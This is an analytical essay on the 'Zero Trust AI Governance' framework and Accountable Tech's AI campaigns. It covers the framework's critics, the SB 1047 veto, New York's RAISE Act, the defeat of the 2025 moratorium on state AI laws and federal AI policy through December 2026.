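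Little published criticism addresses the framework's design directly. Blaze Media's *Left-wing dark money group pushes for AI regulations on 'unaccountable Big Tech'* attacked Accountable Tech's funding and described the rules as heavy, but did not analyse them. The more useful objections concern precautionary regulation in general. Adam Thierer's *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023), published five months before the framework, argued that such rules treat algorithms as "guilty until proven innocent". In later testimony to Congress, published by the think tank R Street, Thierer proposed relying on existing sectoral powers and flexible, risk-based standards. The law article *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) similarly argues that the instinct to legislate on new technology is often stronger than the justification for it.

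Thierer and the groups agree about using existing powers and differ mainly over what to add. The comparison with criminal law is weak, because the presumption of innocence protects people from punishment, and governments already require drug companies to prove their products are safe before selling them. The stronger objection is that useful products might arrive late or never, and the groups do not estimate how much harm this would do.

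### Can anyone prove that a general-purpose model is harmless?

Taken literally, the framework's standard is impossible to meet, because a developer cannot test every future use of a model that writes text, code and advice on any subject. In a Reason article about SB 1047, a California AI bill, deep learning researcher Jeremy Howard compared such models to web browsers and word processors, whose makers cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse them. His objection applies more strongly to the framework, because SB 1047 concerned extreme harms such as mass casualties, while the framework also covers discrimination, privacy and misinformation.

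The AI Now Institute has since conceded much of this point. After a workshop with experts on the FDA and AI, it concluded that FDA-style approval works best for specific applications. It foresaw "potentially intractable challenges" for general-purpose models, because nobody knows the full range of uses in advance and developers make few specific claims that a regulator could test. It suggested requiring documentation of these models and their training data, and borrowing from how financial regulators handle systemic risk.

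The framework's detailed requirements are easier to defend than its headline demand. They refer to "reasonably foreseeable" harms and to mitigation "where that is possible", and they allow different tests for different systems. A company could meet that standard without proving that its model would never cause harm. The FDA similarly weighs a medicine's risks against its benefits rather than requiring it to be harmless. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which applies the FDA's methods to general-purpose models, notes that riskier and more novel products face more testing. But the groups never say whether an AI system could win approval because its benefits outweighed its remaining harms, and many decisions would depend on that.

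Narrower tests would be more practical, because testers can look for a specific capability more easily than they can rule out all harm. In May 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the US government to screen leading developers' models for cyberattack and weapons capabilities, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. Tests like these would miss the discrimination and privacy abuses that most concern the three groups, however.

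### Would the burden favour large firms?

The framework's requirements would probably favor large companies unless Congress also adopted its limits on them. Much of the cost of testing, paperwork and audits doesn't shrink with the size of the company. Howard warned that strict liability rules would leave general-purpose models to big businesses with well-funded legal teams, and the AI Now Institute later called the FDA a clear example of regulatory hurdles reducing competition.

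Lehrich told The Verge that smaller companies might understandably balk at the rules, but that lawmakers could tailor them to a company's size and place in the supply chain. The framework adjusts duties by type of system and place in the supply chain, but not by company size. Lehrich also said developers using open-source models should follow the rules, which would be hard for a small team or a group of volunteers.

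The groups also argue more broadly that separating cloud computing from AI would weaken the largest companies while the new duties took effect. That works only if Congress passes both the separation and the duties, and the framework does not make its approval system conditional on the limits on large firms. Microsoft had lobbied for licensing, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models. Lawmakers could therefore adopt an approval system that large developers accepted and drop the limits on ownership, which would leave those developers better protected from competition. AI Now's managing director, Sarah Myers West, recognised part of this danger, warning in The Verge's *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly* that licensing could become a "superficial checkbox exercise" that spared companies real liability.

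### Who would judge the evidence?

The framework would give "regulators" the power to approve AI systems but does not specify which regulators. The groups write that their comparison with medicines is "not necessarily a call for a new 'FDA for AI'". Winters told CyberScoop that they were not endorsing a new regulator, and Lehrich left it to lawmakers to decide whether dividing the work would make rules more flexible or slow enforcement. In PYMNTS's *AI Policy Group Says Promising Self-Regulation Is Same Thing as No Regulation*, the law professor Cary Coglianese doubted that any single institution could handle AI's varied problems. His doubt favours using existing agencies, but they would need far more money. The FTC's budget was $430 million in 2023, while the FDA's was $7.2 billion in 2024.

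Staff and auditors could also be in short supply. Narayanan and colleagues compared the framework with four other AI governance proposals and found that most assumed the government had enough technical talent and that a capable auditing industry existed. They point to a shortage of technical workers and to auditors who lack independence. The AI Now Institute notes that industry fees pay for about 65 per cent of the FDA's work, by one estimate, which gives companies leverage over their regulator. It also says that auditors of AI would probably need to rent computing power from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, whose products they would be reviewing. It adds that since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so Congress would have to spell out any power to approve AI systems.

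The FDA's own handling of AI is also a warning. Many devices reach the market because they are "substantially equivalent" to an older product, which may itself have been cleared by comparison with a still older one. *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices* (Clinical Research News, 2026) describes research that traced one recent approval back to a device already on sale when the modern rules began in 1976. A regulator facing a new version of a model every few months would be tempted to take the same shortcut, and companies would then have less to prove each time.

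Self-regulation is still unreliable, even given these difficulties. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years, said in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) that nobody was forcing AI companies to work with outside experts on safety. The public had to take the companies' word for their test results. This makes a strong case for an independent judge, although the framework does not identify one.

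### Warnings of extinction, and what the framework leaves out

The groups mention extinction or existential risk three times, always as something that industry leaders say. They accuse these leaders of playing up a distant danger to delay accountability for present harms. They also argue that companies that believe their products could be this dangerous should face rules as strict as those for medicines. This argument does not depend on the warnings being right, and the groups never say whether they believe them. They leave out academic researchers who gave similar warnings, such as Yoshua Bengio, who had signed a well-known statement on extinction risk that May.

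No measure in the framework deals specifically with catastrophe. It does not require tests of whether models can help with biological weapons, protection against model theft or a way to shut a system down. Narayanan and colleagues found that, of the five proposals they examined, only this framework did not rely on identifying and tracking the risks of the most advanced models before they cause harm. Its general duties to foresee harms and report serious risks might cover some of these dangers, but only if a regulator interpreted them that way.

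"Zero Trust AI Governance" has other omissions that would matter to anyone drafting a law. It sets no penalties for releasing a system without approval and no deadlines for regulators' decisions. It does not define "large-scale" AI or "gatekeepers". It names environmental damage as a threat but proposes nothing to reduce it, and it does not discuss military uses of AI. It also does not explain how its federal rules would fit with state AI laws.

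## What AI campaigns has Accountable Tech run, and did they affect policy?

Accountable Tech campaigned on AI for about two years after the framework came out. Its best claim to have affected policy is the July 2025 defeat of a proposed ban on state AI laws, though the group was a small part of a very large opposition.

Influence can mean that journalists or politicians noticed a campaign, that officials put a group's proposal into a law or policy, or that a decision would have gone differently without the group. Showing that officials adopted a proposal requires evidence that they borrowed it, such as matching text or a sponsor who credits the group. The third claim is the hardest to prove because it requires knowing what persuaded the people who made the decision and what everyone else was telling them.

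### The framework's reception

Technology outlets covered the framework in August 2023. The following month, before a week of Senate hearings with technology executives, Accountable Tech bought digital advertisements on Capitol Hill and published a report on promises that companies had broken (Accountable Tech, 2023). One example was OpenAI's rule against using ChatGPT to write political messages aimed at particular groups of voters, which the *Washington Post* found the company had not enforced for months. In its announcement, the group urged legislators to adopt the framework's "zero trust" approach.

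The group's position on voluntary promises had shifted quickly, at least in tone. On 21 July 2023, according to its newsroom, it applauded the Biden administration for bringing companies together around "basic voluntary safeguards". Less than three weeks later, the framework argued against relying on such promises. A group can welcome a first step and still want binding rules.

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Accountable Tech applauded it, but in December joined 16 other groups in a letter criticising it for neglecting AI's effect on the climate. Four days after the order, former President Obama included the framework in a list of recommended reading on AI. He described the list as "a range of viewpoints", so including the framework was not an endorsement. EPIC (2023) publicised the listing under a headline calling the framework "EPIC-backed".

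The list came too late to have affected the order. Obama could have read the framework earlier, but there is no public evidence that he passed it on to anyone drafting the order. Any effect would have been short-lived, since President Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### The election accord and the Schumer roadmap

Twenty companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised in a February 2024 accord to work on identifying and labelling deceptive AI content about elections. Accountable Tech (2024) replied the same day that labels were needed "yesterday" and called for a strong standard for tracing where content came from. In August it joined dozens of groups in asking social media companies for safeguards against political deepfakes.

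The accord's later history supports the complaint about voluntary promises. In December 2024 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, asked all 27 companies that had signed by then what they had done, and only 12 answered. It based its ratings largely on the companies' own reports. But there is no evidence that Accountable Tech's criticism changed how any of the companies behaved.

The group later misdescribed its work on the accord. In a September 2024 statement, Accountable Tech (2024) wrote that in 2023 it had published advertisements and a report on promises in the accord that companies had broken. The accord did not exist in 2023, and the group's report that year concerned other promises. The error was probably careless drafting, but it is a reason to check the group's account of its record against the dates.

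Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, published a "roadmap" for AI legislation on 15 May 2024, after a year of closed-door meetings called Insight Forums. Gill called the forums a "dream scenario" for the industry. Accountable Tech (2024) argued that the roadmap was concrete about industry's priorities but vague about inequality, elections and AI's demand for energy. The Hill, Vanity Fair and Fast Company reported the criticism. The AI Now Institute and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights made similar complaints.

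Accountable Tech's response to the roadmap drew only attention, because the document was already finished. The group had tried to influence Schumer earlier, when it and 19 other groups wrote to him in October 2023 about the pay and safety of workers who label data for AI systems. Gill's verdict on the roadmap suggests that such lobbying had achieved little.

### Bills in California and New York

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them before release and submit to outside audits. Both requirements resemble parts of the framework, though the bill focused more narrowly on catastrophic harms. Accountable Tech asked Californians to contact their Assembly members and reported hundreds of emails and dozens of calls. After the Assembly passed the bill in August 2024, the group turned to Governor Gavin Newsom. It collected more than 7,300 signatures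 on a petition and directed over 550 emails and nearly 100 calls to his office.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September despite the group's support for it. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) quoted the group calling the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies", as did several other outlets.

Its part in the campaign was also modest. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post by the bill's supporters on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the group with the petition but puts calls to the governor's office in September at more than 4,000. On those figures, Accountable Tech produced less than 3 per cent of the calls. The petition was global, so many who signed it may not have been Newsom's constituents. More than 125 Hollywood figures also urged him to sign the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety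 bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Meta, OpenAI and Google all opposed it. It is hard to fault a small advocacy group for failing to persuade Newsom when the Hollywood figures failed too.

New York's RAISE Act, which required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, fared better. Accountable Tech (2025) praised its passage through the legislature in June 2025 and urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it. Opponents saw it as the kind of precautionary rule the framework had proposed. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* objected to yearly independent audits and to the possibility that developers would need approval before releasing a model.

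Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after negotiations that brought it closer to a law California had passed that year. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York's technology companies, welcomed the final version as "largely" aligned with California's. Accountable Tech's public contribution was one endorsement among many, and there is no sign that it affected the text.

### The 2025 moratorium

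On 22 May 2025, the House of Representatives narrowly passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Overriding state laws with federal law is called preemption. Because Congress was passing little AI legislation of its own, state laws were the best chance groups like Accountable Tech had of getting binding rules.

Accountable Tech organised a petition against the proposed moratorium on state AI laws with Americans for Responsible Innovation and Public Citizen, a consumer group. Axios' *Nonprofits launch petition against AI moratorium* (2025) reported on 4 June that more than 25,000 people had signed. MacKenzie's *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption* gives the same figure for the first two weeks and quotes Alison Rice, Accountable Tech's campaign director, calling the ban "a gift to Big Tech, full stop".

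By 17 June the campaign had collected more than 60,000 signatures, according to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025). Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group with a far larger audience, and Consumer Reports were by then helping to run the campaign, and ten more groups supported it. Neither announcement breaks the signatures down by organisation. Sixty thousand signatures is an average of 1,200 per state, enough for a senator's staff to notice but hardly enough to put much pressure on a senator.

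Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, was the moratorium's main sponsor in the Senate. To get it past the Byrd Rule, which keeps mainly non-budgetary measures out of this type of bill, he made the moratorium a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that this backfired. Advocacy groups warned that states with AI laws could lose access to the full $42 billion broadband programme, not just the $500 million in new money.

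Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who opposed the moratorium, then agreed on a weaker version with Cruz. Groups attacked what they described as a loophole that would remove Tennessee's protections for children and artists. Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey in moving to strike the whole provision. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

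The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Cruz himself voted to strike the provision after the deal collapsed. He said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Cruz had an interest in saying so, but if he was even roughly right, the result depended on a few Republicans, perhaps on Blackburn alone.

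Accountable Tech was not well placed to persuade Republican senators. The Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) gives conservatives most of the credit for defeating the moratorium and mentions "tech watchdogs" only in passing. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, urged viewers of Steve Bannon's show to call their senators and said he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. The Heritage Foundation and Republican state officials also weighed in. Adam Thierer, who first proposed the moratorium, told the Associated Press that hostility to Big Tech among Republicans was "the differentiating factor".

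State governments were also a major force against the moratorium. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* counts 40 attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents. Demand Progress, another advocacy group, may have organised a larger nonprofit effort than the petition. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reports that the group had brought together more than 140 civil society organisations.

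Advocacy groups probably affected the outcome. Axios reports that they warned about broadband money and then attacked the compromise shortly before Blackburn dropped it. Blackburn cited "problems with the language", which is consistent with the groups having influenced her. But Axios does not name Accountable Tech among the groups that made either argument.

In a fairly modest statement after the vote, Gill said Accountable Tech was "proud to have joined dozens of organizations mobilizing thousands of calls and messages" (Accountable Tech, 2025), which is consistent with the rest of the record. Gill also applauded the Senate "for listening", which implies that the calls influenced the vote, but that is harder to show.

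Cruz gave the left even more credit than Gill did. He blamed, among others, "radical left-wing groups" that wanted states to impose "woke AI". PBS pointed out that he didn't mention the many Republican officials who had opposed him. Blaming the left let him avoid criticizing his own party, so his complaint is poor evidence that groups like Accountable Tech are powerful.

The moratorium would almost certainly have failed even if Accountable Tech had stayed out of the fight. The petition against it had larger organisers, and the Republican opposition did not depend on the petition. Accountable Tech's partners later petitioned a House Democratic commission on AI to oppose preemption without its help. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption* shows that Demand Progress was the third organiser instead. Without the whole coalition,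 the result on the moratorium might have been closer.

### After the vote

After the moratorium was defeated, House Republicans tried to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill in late 2025 and failed, Semafor reported. Trump then ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. Issue One, a political reform group, condemned the order. In January 2026, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition letter, asked Congress for temporary preemption to keep the rules from fragmenting while lawmakers wrote a national framework.

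The task force soon had a success in Colorado, whose AI Act was meant to prevent discrimination by automated systems. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act in April 2026, and the Justice Department intervened on its side. Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that Colorado agreed to pause enforcement the same day and that a court blocked the act three days later. State lawmakers then advanced a narrower replacement. Jung, a lawyer at TechFreedom, favours preemption, but the sequence is a matter of court record. The Senate vote had protected state laws from a different threat, but the best-known of them was blocked within a year.

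Accountable Tech's last known AI coalition was the People's AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to the AI Now Institute, more than 90 groups launched it to counter the Trump administration's forthcoming AI plan. All three organisations behind the framework joined, along with trade unions and environmental groups. The coalition called for shared prosperity, public well-being, sustainability and security, and left the specific policies to its members. These aims are too broad to tell whether anyone adopted them, and the White House went ahead with its own plan.

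No campaign by Accountable Tech itself has come to light from 2026, whether on preemption, chatbots, data centres or the midterm elections. This is what one would expect, since the group had wound down. Its allies continued:

- **Preemption:** Design It For Us, the youth coalition to which Accountable Tech handed its efforts, backed a petition urging Representative Lori Trahan not to support a ban on state AI laws. MacKenzie, in *Voters Warn Trahan*, reports more than 3,800 signatures from Massachusetts voters.
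- **Chatbots:** EPIC helped write a model bill that legislators introduced in seven states, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2026).
- **Data centres:** the AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* linked local campaigns against data centres to the defence of state AI laws.
- **Midterms:** The Tech Oversight Project's *Coalition Letter* (2026) asked Democrats to reject the support of Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors.

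None of this counts as Accountable Tech's own work, although the first item continues a cause it had supported. In the group's farewell message, Gill lists three achievements on privacy and social media, followed by "and more", but names no AI law or policy, not even the moratorium vote.

### Where the framework's demands stand in December 2026

Most of the framework's demands have not become federal law. No US law enacts its boldest demand, which would stop Amazon, Google and Microsoft from owning large AI businesses alongside their cloud services. In April 2026 a California Senate committee rejected a milder competition bill, the BASED Act, which the think tank ITIF had opposed as European-style antitrust regulation. ITIF's *News Room* also records that a House Republican introduced a national data privacy bill that month, so Congress was still at an early stage of considering the limits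 on personal data that the framework wanted.

States have gone further. Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act of 2024 allows companies to collect sensitive data only when "strictly necessary" for something the customer requested, which closely matches the framework's rule. Texas bars its government agencies from using AI for social scoring. New York and California require the largest developers to publish safety plans, but not to get approval before releasing a model. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* reports that Democratic-led states moved ahead with broad proposals while bills stalled elsewhere. The state laws may not all last. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft bill that would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI models, according to Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips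 States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*.

One of the framework's bans does exist in federal law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. But a law's resemblance to an earlier demand is weak evidence that the demand influenced it. The act's lead sponsor, Ted Cruz, was very unlikely to be taking direction from Accountable Tech. Concern about sexual deepfakes was widespread, and many people came to support a ban independently.

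Federal agencies can also still apply the older civil rights and consumer laws, as the framework recommended, but they already had the authority to do so. Trump weakened the Federal Trade Commission, the agency on which the framework relied most, by dismissing two of its commissioners in March 2025 despite Accountable Tech's protests.

The federal government has moved some way toward proof of safety before release, though without passing a law. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that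 the result amounts to licensing in practice. The three groups had wanted published rules and a public record of each system's risks, but officials have refused to release information about how this arrangement works.

AI companies have also agreed to outside audits. On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The companies must therefore choose their auditors a month before minimum standards for their internal controls are due, on 31 January 2027.

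The accord therefore shares the framework's aim of outside audits but keeps the self-regulation that the framework was written to replace.
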